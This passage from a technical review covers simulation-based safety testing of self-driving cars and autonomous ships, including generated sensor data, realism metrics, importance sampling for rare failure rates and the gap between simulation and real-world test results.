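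The Singapore tracks have natural variation but lack the reactions that the ISM provides. A tester could use generated tracks as waypoints for ISM ships, which would give those ships the variation they lack. In the Singapore Strait, though, the ISM would first need rules for shallow water and traffic lanes.

### Generated camera images and laser scans

The methods described so far generate positions and speeds, which is enough to test a planner that receives a list of objects. A test of the complete driving system also needs sensor data. A world model here is a generative model that predicts what a vehicle's sensors would record next, given what the vehicle does.

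The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, produces both camera images and lidar data, the three-dimensional point clouds from laser scanners. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can control a simulation in several ways:

- **Driving actions.** The model can start from a recorded drive and show what the sensors would have recorded had the car taken a different route.
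- **Scene layout.** Engineers can change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- **Text.** A written instruction can change the weather or time of day, or create a new scene.
- **Ordinary video.** The model can convert dashcam footage into the images and laser scans that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

Waymo says it wants to prepare its software for rare situations before its cars meet them on the road. Its examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a vehicle driving the wrong way and an elephant. It also wants to examine past decisions, for example whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on. Older methods reconstruct a recorded scene in three dimensions, but their images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. Waymo says the new model stays realistic in such cases because it can generate what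 the cameras never recorded.

The February announcement includes demonstration videos and interactive laser scans as evidence of accuracy, but no figures for how closely the generated data match real sensor data, or for how often Waymo's software makes the same decision in a generated scene and a real one. Waymo may well have such figures, since it has enough recorded drives to make the comparison for ordinary traffic. The comparison would be much harder for the rare scenes that are the model's main attraction. Waymo says the model lets it explore situations its fleet has never observed, so it has no recordings of its own to compare them with.

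Other companies have built similar systems. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) presents a video model for training and evaluating driving software. OmniDreams, a model from the chip maker NVIDIA (2026), can generate storms, a mattress on a car roof or pedestrians who react as the vehicle approaches.

Good-looking images are weak evidence that such a model is a good simulator. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two driving world models and found that the one with better images followed the car's actions less accurately. Suppose a planner brakes hard enough to avoid a pedestrian, but the generated video shows the car slowing only gently. The test would record a collision that the planner had avoided. If the video instead showed the car braking harder than the planner commanded, the test would hide a real failure.

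Oefinger and colleagues therefore propose a series of checks that a model should pass before anyone uses its results as safety evidence. The checks start with image quality and then test whether the simulated world responds correctly to actions. Errors can also build up during a run. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, warns that a model with a good open-loop score can drift badly once its own output becomes its next input.

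### How researchers measure realism

A common method compares how often each value occurs in recorded and simulated traffic. Zhong and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, do this for acceleration and jerk. They make a histogram of each set of values and calculate how far the values in one would have to move, on average, to match the other. Suppose acceleration is near zero in 90% of recorded moments and near 2 m/s² in the other 10%, while in simulation the shares are 80% and 20%. Matching the histograms means moving 10% of the values by 2 m/s², so the average distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 m/s².

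The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge uses nine measurements:

| Group | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Motion | speed, acceleration, turning rate and how fast the turning rate changes |
| Interaction | distance to the nearest object, time to collision, collisions |
| Road | distance to the road edge, leaving the road |

For each recorded scene, entrants submit 32 simulated futures. The organisers build a histogram of each measurement from these futures and use it to calculate the probability of the recorded values. If the recorded car slowed to 5 m/s and many simulated cars did too, the score is high. The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road each count twice as much as any other measurement. The score rewards variety because it depends on the whole range of futures. In an early test, 32 different futures from the same model scored 11% higher than 32 identical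 ones.

In 2023, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. Copying the recorded movements scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. The constant-speed car scored 0.399 in the 2025 ranking, so results from different years aren't comparable. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a long-established simulator whose cars follow hand-written rules.

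### Why a good score says little about rare events

Both methods average over a large amount of ordinary traffic, so rare events barely affect their scores. Suppose real drivers brake at 8 m/s² in one moment out of 100,000, and the simulated ones brake at only 1 m/s² in those moments. The simulated traffic would then contain no emergency braking, but the distance between the histograms would grow by at most 0.00001 × 7 = 0.00007 m/s², almost 3,000 times less than the difference in the earlier example. The challenge's score is an average over scenes, so if one scene in 10,000 contained a near-collision, getting it completely wrong would lower the score by at most 0.0001.

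A high score can even require agents to leave out dangerous behaviour. The recorded movements in the challenge scored a perfect 1.000 on collisions, which no entrant's agents matched, and several teams added steps to remove collisions from their simulations. Montali and colleagues point out that this removes part of real traffic, which includes distracted drivers and crashes. They attribute the problem partly to their dataset, which contains few such cases. Generators trained to produce dangerous scenes from recordings face the same shortage, according to *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026).

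The challenge also doesn't test how agents respond to an unfamiliar planner, because each team supplies the models for both the autonomous vehicle and the traffic around it. An agent that behaves naturally near cars like those in its training data may behave oddly near one that stops without warning. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the agents with planners that the entrants don't control, and adding more close calls and collisions to the evaluation data.

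For ships, even collecting close calls is difficult. Krasowski and colleagues used 49 recorded encounters, which were all that remained after filtering about 30 gigabytes of AIS data from a month of traffic off the US coast.

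## Estimating how often a planner fails

A search for failures produces a list of counterexamples. Developers can use the list to repair the planner, but a regulator deciding whether to allow it on the road also needs to know how often it would fail there. The list doesn't contain that information, because the search generates dangerous situations far more often than they occur in traffic.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In every run, a car cut in ahead of the truck, and a program added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The runs differed in how the program chose those errors:

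| How the program chose the errors | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0% |
| With a diffusion model trained to produce failures | 300 | 3.1% |
| With adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

Only the random runs can be used to estimate the planner's failure rate directly. None of the 2,000 runs ended in a collision, so the rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, for errors of the assumed size. Neither 3.1% nor 94.6% is the failure rate, because the planner was the same throughout.

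Percentages from a prepared list of scenarios have the same limitation. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the open-source driving system Autoware Universe had a collision in 79% of the simulated cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. But they had chosen more cases from the high-risk end of the range.

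### The cost of plain random simulation

The direct way to estimate a rate is to draw encounters at random with their natural frequencies, run each one and count the failures. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. The formula for test miles applies to runs too: if the planner fails with a small probability p per encounter, the relative standard error ε after N runs is about 1/√(pN), which gives

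N = 1 / (p·ε²).

For a failure probability of one in a million and a relative standard error of 10%, the required number of runs, N, is 1 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.01), or 100 million. The planner would fail in about 100 of them.

A very simple simulator can complete hundreds of millions of runs. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports roughly 800 million runs of two cars meeting at a junction, which took three weeks and produced about 5,000 failures. Warner and colleagues tested a commercial planner in a detailed simulator, where each random run took about 47 seconds. At that speed, 100 million runs on the same equipment would take 150 years, and the developer would have to start again after every change to the planner.

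### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of encounter x in traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the planner fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of P(x)·I(x) over all encounters. Now let q(x) be the probability with which the test program draws x. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

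p = Σ P(x)·I(x) = Σ q(x)·[P(x)/q(x)]·I(x).

The right-hand side is the average of [P(x)/q(x)]·I(x) over encounters drawn with the probabilities q. A tester can therefore run n such encounters, give each failure the weight P(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by n.

Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is a cut-in at a short gap, that the planner crashes in one in 1,000 of these, and that it never crashes otherwise. Its true rate is one crash per million encounters. The tester makes half of all runs short-gap cut-ins, so each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 200,000 runs, 100,000 are short-gap cut-ins and about 100 of them end in a crash. The raw share of crashes is one in 2,000, which is 500 times too high. The weighted estimate is

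100 × 0.002 / 200,000 = 0.000001,

or one per million, which is correct. The relative standard error is about 10%, as it would be after 100 million plain runs.

### A failure region that the sampler misses

Now suppose the planner has a second weakness. In one encounter in 100,000, another vehicle runs a red light, and the planner crashes in a fifth of these cases. This adds two crashes per million encounters, so the true rate is three per million.

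The tester doesn't know about this weakness and uses the same sampler, with the other half of the runs drawn from all remaining encounters in their natural proportions. Only about one of 200,000 runs will contain a vehicle running a red light, and there is an 82% chance that no crash involving such a vehicle occurs. In that case, the tester reports one crash per million with a standard error of 10%, although the true rate is three times as high. The tester can't detect this error from the results, because the standard error depends only on the failures that occurred.

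If one of these crashes occurs, its weight is about 2, a thousand times the weight of a cut-in crash, and the estimate jumps to about 11 per million. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions they average the true rate of three per million, but a tester usually has only one estimate. If the sampler leaves out vehicles running red lights, the estimate is too low even on average. The method is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every possible encounter in which the planner can fail.

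The tester could have noticed the problem by examining the two halves separately. None of the 100,000 other encounters ended in a crash, but that shows only, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate in such encounters is below about 30 per million, a limit thirty times the reported estimate.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this kind of failure in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Test designers often use a simple driver model as a stand-in for the car under test, to predict which situations will be dangerous for it. Yang and colleagues built a sampler around a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the tested car. The sampler's estimate did not converge to the crash rate from plain simulation, probably because it left out situations that were dangerous only for the less cautious car. They could detect the error by comparing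 the estimate with the plain simulation result, which takes about 123 million tests to obtain at the precision they required.

A mixture of three stand-ins with different driving styles corrected the estimate. The corrected estimate agreed with plain simulation for all three planners tested and needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests. Adjusting the mixture to each planner increased this to 43 to 46 times fewer. One planner was identical to one of the stand-ins, which made that case easy, but a planner trained by reinforcement learning gave similar results.

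Another remedy is to choose a sampler that assigns more probability to regions far from the failures already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests this on a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. A conventional sampler missed the third region and gave a biased estimate, whereas the broader one came closer to the true value. That value was known from 100 million plain runs, but no such reference exists for a new commercial planner.

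### Samplers that learn from earlier runs

An ideal sampler would draw only encounters in which the planner fails, in proportion to how often they occur. Every failure would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, and a single run would give the exact answer. Building this sampler requires knowing the answer already, but a program can approach it step by step. The cross-entropy method does so as follows:

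1. Draw several thousand scenarios, at first with their natural probabilities, and run them.
2. Select the most dangerous 1%, whether or not they count as failures.
3. Move the sampling distribution towards them, giving more influence to those that are likely in real traffic.
4. Repeat until the selected scenarios are dangerous enough to count as failures.
5. Draw new scenarios from the final distribution and calculate the weighted estimate.

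O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied this to six cars on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks trained on videos of real highway traffic drove five of the cars. The program could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 numbers inside the networks that affected how the five cars drove. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table shows the estimated number of dangerous events per million runs for a learned driver that used laser scans, with standard errors:

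| Method and number of runs | Below 0.14 s | Below 0.19 s |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| Plain, 100,000 | 20 ± 14 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,080 ± 95 |

For the rarer event, the cross-entropy estimate is more precise than one from plain simulation with the same number of runs. But the 100,000 runs exclude those used for learning, which the program set to 100 rounds of 5,000. With all 600,000 runs, plain simulation would have had a standard error of about 5 per million, so the method did not reduce the number of runs needed in this case. It helps more when failures are rarer. For a second driver that used camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and the sampler produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

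The cross-entropy estimates also tend to be low. At 0.19 seconds, the estimate was 19% below the one from the long plain run, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-based driver, it was 33 to 56% below the plain estimate at all four thresholds. Those four results come from the same runs, so they could all be low by chance, but a sampler that missed some of the dangerous situations would produce the same pattern.

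### Changing only the critical moments

Importance sampling becomes unstable when a run contains many decisions. Eight cars that each make ten decisions a second for 20 seconds make 1,600 decisions, and the run's weight is the product of P/q over all of them. If every ratio is 1.01, the weight is about 8 million. If every ratio is 0.99, it is about one ten-millionth. A few runs with enormous weights can then determine the whole estimate.

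*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by leaving almost every driving decision unchanged. The surrounding cars follow a traffic model based on recorded driving until one of them could cause a crash within about a second. A neural network then sets the probability that this car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in. The other cars keep following the traffic model, so their ratios are exactly 1.

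Training such a network is difficult because most moments contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments, more than 99% of the total, and connected the remaining ones so that the network learned only from them. They call this dense reinforcement learning. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

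| Simulated road and distance per test | Plain simulation | Learned traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |

These counts exclude the simulations used to train the network. However, the trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without further training, again reducing the count by a factor of about 1,000, so a tester can train the network once and use it to test several planners.

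On the two-lane road, the car under test crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs with the learned traffic, but in only 1.58 of every 10 million with natural traffic. The raw rate was therefore about 20,000 times too high. After correction with the weights, it agreed with the rate Feng and colleagues found in 234 million plain simulation runs. Those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison would probably not have revealed a bias of 10 or 20%.

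The test's accuracy also depended on how the network's training data were collected. In one version, the network controlled the traffic it learned from, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. If the network missed a manoeuvre that led to crashes, that manoeuvre never appeared in the training data, so the error was never corrected. The network could also improve its training score by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate. The successful version collected its training data with a fixed rule, which gave the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1% at critical moments.

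Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among simulated traffic on two test tracks. They estimated the crash rate to within 30% using 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They used a simplified traffic model to keep the number of tests manageable. The tests show that the procedure works with a real car, but the resulting crash rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

### A crash rate for a complete driving system

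In their two-part study from October 2026, Liu and colleagues applied the same approach to a complete urban route. Autoware Universe drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has roundabouts, traffic lights and a main road. The simulations took about 936 hours. After weighting, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 per million miles. The system received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate doesn't include crashes that camera or laser scanner errors might have caused.

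The same laps also revealed faults that the testers hadn't looked for. In one roundabout, Autoware got permanently stuck after changing its path to avoid a vehicle that was edging in. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. Autoware's developers have since corrected the fault.

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) argues that developers need the same simulations to provide both a failure rate for the release decision and new failures to repair. It warns that samplers built around known failures are poor at finding new ones. Such a sampler can also leave undiscovered failures out of its rate estimate, as in the red-light example.

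### Where the natural frequencies come from

Every weight contains P(x), the frequency of an encounter in real traffic, so any error in P carries directly into the estimated crash rate. If short-gap cut-ins in the earlier example actually make up one encounter in 500, not the assumed one in 1,000, each weight should be 0.004 and the true crash rate is two per million. The tester would still report one per million with a standard error of 10%, and running more simulations would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

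For rare encounters, P has to be estimated from real recordings, and simulation was needed because those are scarce. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset. If one cut-in in 1,000 is dangerous in a particular way, the dataset should contain about 12 of them, enough to estimate their frequency to within roughly 30%. If only one in 100,000 is, there is an 89% chance that the dataset contains none. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that the frequency is below about one in 3,900. If a planner crashes in a fifth of such cases, they could cause anywhere from zero to 51 crashes per million cut-ins.

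Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, acknowledge that a traffic model can reproduce ordinary driving and still produce the wrong number of crashes, so they add human error. At each time step, a simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. A program then adjusts the probabilities of different kinds of error until the mix of crash types resembles the one in crash records. It calculates each adjustment as if doubling the probability of an error doubled the resulting crashes. Because this holds only for small changes, the program adjusts the probabilities in several rounds.

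In the finished model, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the recorded 3.00. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program had adjusted the traffic to resemble crash records. Different mixtures of errors could also produce the same number of human crashes but very different numbers for an automated car. For example, Autoware reacts to a driver who enters a roundabout without yielding only once the other vehicle is in its path. If simulated drivers make this mistake twice as often as real ones, the number of Autoware crashes from this cause will be about double the true number, even if the total for human drivers is correct.

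An error of that size hardly matters for a system that crashes 1,000 times as often as people do, but it would matter a great deal if the system's estimated crash rate were 20% below the human rate.

Diffusion models can represent more complicated traffic, but they have the same problem. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) steers a learned model towards failures and proves that exact weights can undo the steering and recover the failure rate in the learned model's traffic. The weights can't correct for a hazard that the model produces too rarely because its training data contained few examples of it.

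Testers can at least find out how much the assumptions matter. If they have stored every decision and its sampling probability, they can reweight the same runs for a different traffic model, provided the sampler covered the situations common in that model. They can then report a range of failure rates instead of one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) does a similar analysis with a mathematical model of accidents, to identify which uncertain quantities affect the accident rate most and so are worth collecting more data on.

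Warner and colleagues replaced the natural distribution of sensor errors with a requirement. In their model, the error in the other car's position along the road can have a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance, or 2 m at a distance of 50 m. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This removes the need to measure each sensor's noise, but a developer can't set a similar requirement for how often other drivers run red lights.

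A failure rate estimated from simulation, like one estimated from road crash records, relies on the assumption that the software and its surroundings stay the same. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that this may not be true.

### Failure rates for ships

No comparable failure rate for an autonomous ship's planner appears to have been published. Maritime researchers have used some of the same mathematics for other purposes. *Use of Falsification to Find Rare Failure Modes* uses the cross-entropy method to find failures in a ship's collision-avoidance algorithm with fewer simulations. *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2023) describes a planner that uses the method during a voyage to estimate the probability of colliding with a nearby ship. That probability helps the planner choose a manoeuvre but doesn't measure how often the planner's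 choices fail.

*Fast Collision Probability Estimation Based on Finite-Dimensional Monte Carlo Method* (2020) also describes collision-risk models for whole waterways, which testers could adapt. They could keep the number of potential encounters, which AIS data supply reasonably well, and run simulations with the planner controlling one ship to estimate how often the ships fail to avoid each other.

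The number of simulation runs might not be the main obstacle to estimating how often a planner fails. If a planner failed in 1.3 of every 10,000 crossings, the default rate IWRAP assumes for human crews, plain simulation would need about 770,000 encounters to estimate that rate with a relative standard error of 10%. At 100 time steps per encounter, that is 77 million steps, not much more than Müller and colleagues may have used to train one planner with falsification.

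The behaviour of the other ship is harder to estimate. Suppose a planner avoids every ship that follows the rules but collides in 5% of encounters with a ship that should give way and doesn't. In a million encounters where the other ship should give way, the planner would have 50 collisions if one ship in 1,000 fails to do so, and 5 if one in 10,000 fails. AIS archives are a poor basis for estimating how often ships fail to give way, because they rarely show whether a ship broke the rules.

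## Whether results from simulation hold on the road and at sea

A failure rate calculated from simulated encounters may not apply to the real vehicle. That depends on how closely the simulator reproduces what the sensors detect, how the vehicle moves, how long the software takes to run and how other people react. Engineers call the differences between simulation and reality the simulation-to-reality gap.

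The gap between simulation and reality can cause false alarms and missed failures. In a false alarm, the planner fails only in simulation, so engineers spend time on a fault that the vehicle doesn't have. A missed failure is one that would happen in reality but doesn't appear in simulation. Missed failures are usually more dangerous, because testers have little reason to look again at a scenario that the planner passed.

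### Where the differences arise

| Source | Example of a false alarm | Example of a missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The software mistakes a badly drawn shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard. | The software detects a pedestrian at 40 m in clean simulated images, but a real camera facing a low sun would pick her up at 15 m. |
| Car dynamics | The simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones. | The simulated tyres grip a wet road as if it were dry. |
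| Ship dynamics | A simulated current pushes own ship towards another ship that it should also be moving. | The simulated ship answers the helm faster than the real one. |
| Timing | An overloaded test computer delays the planner's commands. | The simulator pauses while the planner calculates. |
| Other people | A replayed car drives into the back of a planner that braked sensibly. | Simulated drivers always make room for a planner that pushes in. |

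Small simulation errors can change a test's verdict when the scenario is close to the limit between passing and failing. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s has to stop for an obstacle 18 m away. If the simulated tyres allow braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in about 14 m and passes the test. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the real car would need 22.5 m and would hit the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s. Even on a dry road, a delay of 0.3 seconds that the simulator leaves out would add 4.5 m, just enough for the car to hit the obstacle. If the obstacle were 40 m away, neither error would change the verdict.

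Ships respond much more slowly than road vehicles. In the earlier crossing example, two ships at 5 m/s would meet after 200 seconds. If own ship turns 45 degrees to starboard at once in simulation, it passes 541 m from the other. If the real ship needs 40 seconds longer to turn, it will pass only about 430 m away and fail a 500 m requirement that it met in simulation.

A steady current that is the same everywhere carries both ships equally, so it doesn't change how close they pass. But if a simulator applies a 0.5 m/s current only to own ship, for example because the other ship replays a recorded track, the current shifts own ship by 100 m in 200 seconds. Wind, unlike a uniform current, changes the ships' relative motion because it pushes a high-sided container ship further than a low tanker.

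Vekinis and Perantonis (2023), in *Aeolus Ocean*, point out that many simulated studies of ship collision avoidance leave out factors such as the force of wind and waves, the effect of weather and darkness on detection, and a vessel's pitch, roll and heave (up-and-down movement). Rolling affects what the software detects as well as how the ship moves, because the cameras and radar roll with the ship.

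Researchers have studied these differences unevenly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality for road vehicles. Of these, 84 dealt only with sensor input, 21 only with the vehicle's motion and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. Just 34 reported a safety outcome such as a collision rate. A better camera model may leave the test result unchanged, so a study that measures only image quality doesn't show whether the simulator produces the correct test result.

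### A formal scenario repeated on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) directly compared the verdicts from simulation and from a test track. They believed theirs was the first study to take a formally specified scenario from simulation to a track with a real car. In the scenario, set at a junction at GoMentum Station, a test facility in California, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, pauses in the road and then walks on. Three numbers define each concrete scenario: how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far she walks before pausing, and how long she pauses.

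They wrote the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for describing a range of situations and how probable each is. The requirement was G(distance > 2.5 m), measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead had to stay more than about 40 cm from the bumper.

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running version 3.5 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The simulator ran the same software in a detailed copy of the site built from laser scans and photographs. A search tool called VerifAI drew 1,294 scenarios at random from the Scenic description, and about 2% violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues plotted the results and selected seven scenarios. Two were unsafe in simulation, two were well inside the safe region, and three were marginal, meaning they passed but lay close to scenarios that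 failed.

On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The team carried out 23 runs:

| Scenario | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
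| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs (62.5%) of scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 track runs (93.3%) of scenarios that passed in simulation were safe. The exception was a near miss in a marginal scenario.

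If simulation had no bearing on the track results, a link this strong would appear only about 1% of the time. The individual percentages are much less certain. With so few runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be anywhere from 24% to 91%. These calculations also treat repeated runs of one scenario as independent, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

The 93% figure is also a poor guide to how many failures a tester would miss. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated scenarios were unsafe, and at the rate seen on the track, about 16 of those would be unsafe with the real car. The other 1,268 passed in simulation, but if 1% of them were unsafe in reality, the simulator would have missed about 13 dangerous scenarios. The track runs can't show whether the true share is 1%, because ten of the 15 came from the marginal scenarios, where a disagreement was most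 likely.

### Why the track results differed

Part of the disagreement came from the track equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so a team member triggered it by hand when a countdown ended. In Marginal 2, the closest distance varied by 11 m between runs meant to repeat the same scenario.

To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues worked out when and how the dummy had actually moved in four track runs, then simulated each run five times with that movement. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths and counts one metre or one second as 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by only 1 to 4.

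A tester could use this distance to extend a guarantee from simulation to the track. If the real car may be up to 5 m from its simulated position, the simulated car must stay more than 7.5 m from the pedestrian to guarantee that the real car stays more than 2.5 m away. None of the seven scenarios met that standard. The simulator was good enough for choosing which scenarios to try on the track, but not for replacing the track tests.

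Fremont and colleagues suggest several causes for the remaining difference. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. Apollo would not start from the exact position used on the track, so they moved the simulated car slightly. The simulated laser scanner produced fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on a different computer. The simulator always gave the same output for the same input, so the variation between repeated simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

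The six unsafe track runs also had different causes. In four, Apollo's planner switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian dummy and going ahead of it. In one, the software wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. The sixth, a collision, happened after the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A simulation that gives the planner exact positions could reproduce the planner's switching but not the detection failure.

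### Matched runs with a small car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tried to find out which part of a simulator causes the wrong verdicts. They tested two driving systems using a small model car with a camera and a laser depth sensor on an indoor track with stationary obstacles. One system was a neural network that had learned from real drives to steer directly from camera images. The other detected obstacles with the laser sensor and passed their positions to a conventional planner.

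Each system drove matched courses in four ways. In the first, everything was real. In the second, everything except the driving software was simulated. In the third, the real car moved around the track but the software received simulated sensor data. In the fourth, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table shows failures, meaning that the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

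| System and course | All real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Laser sensor and planner, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any of the four ways, and the system with the laser sensor also had no failures in the unfamiliar room.

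The first row shows a clear false alarm. The camera network failed with simulated images even when the real car was moving, and succeeded with mostly real images, so the simulated images caused the failures, not the car's motion. The network was trained only on real images, which probably made simulated ones harder for it. The other two rows show real failures that did not appear in simulation. In the unfamiliar room, the simulation did not reproduce the visual changes that caused the network's errors.

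For the system with the laser sensor, the researchers then skipped the detection step and gave the planner the exact position of every obstacle. The system completed all eight runs on the real track and all eight in simulation, and the average difference between real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The simulator therefore represented the planner well when the planner had exact obstacle positions. The failures came from detection errors, which the simulator did not include.

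This matters for any result from a simulation that supplies perfect positions, including the crash rate Liu and colleagues reported for Autoware. Such a test can find real faults in the planner, but passing it doesn't show that the complete vehicle is safe.

The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one. Its turning radius was 45% smaller to the left and 14% smaller to the right, probably because the simulator's developers had adjusted it to match right turns. This barely affected the runs with exact obstacle positions, because the controller kept correcting the car's path. A full-size car at the limit of its tyres' grip is less able to correct its path, so the experiment doesn't show that errors in the motion model are generally harmless. The obstacles also never moved, so the experiment couldn't test how other road users react.

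### Evidence from ships

Few comparisons of this kind appear to have been published for ships, though some researchers are working on the problem. *Sim2Sea* (2026), for example, deals with transferring a navigation program from simulation to real vessels in congested waters.

*Solgenia* (2025) describes a test vessel for autonomous water taxis. Its developers carried out the same manoeuvres on the water and in a simulation connected to real control hardware. In one experiment, the real vessel used 4.2 kJ more energy than the simulated one, about what a 1 kW motor uses in four seconds, and was 0.34 m less accurate. In another, the differences were 2.1 kJ and 0.17 m. In a collision-avoidance trial on the Rhine, with a ferry and a rowing boat as obstacles, the real vessel again used slightly more energy and was slightly less accurate. The developers concluded that their model describes the vessel's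 motion very accurately.

An error of 0.34 m matters when a vessel is docking but hardly matters when ships pass hundreds of metres apart. The result is good evidence for the motion model of one small vessel, but it doesn't show whether the encounters that a simulator marks as unsafe are the ones in which the vessel would really fail. Fremont and colleagues tested this for a car.

Müller and colleagues, Sitorus and colleagues, and Vatle and colleagues all found ship failures only in simulation. Vatle and colleagues came closest to a real vessel, because they tested software from the ferry milliAmpere 2. The ferry's passenger trial in Trondheim is evidence that it could operate in a real canal, but the trial did not provide matched runs for checking the simulated collisions.

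Several of the ship studies also assume perfect knowledge of surrounding vessels. Müller and colleagues' planner, the collision-avoidance system that Sitorus and colleagues tested, and the ships in the Intelligent Sailing Model all work directly from the simulated state of other ships. Vatle and colleagues added errors to the ferry's estimate of another vessel's position. Vekinis and Perantonis went further by simulating simplified radar and sonar, as well as a camera whose images a neural network searches for vessels. If the result from the small car applies at sea, tests with perfect knowledge will miss failures caused by late or wrong detection.

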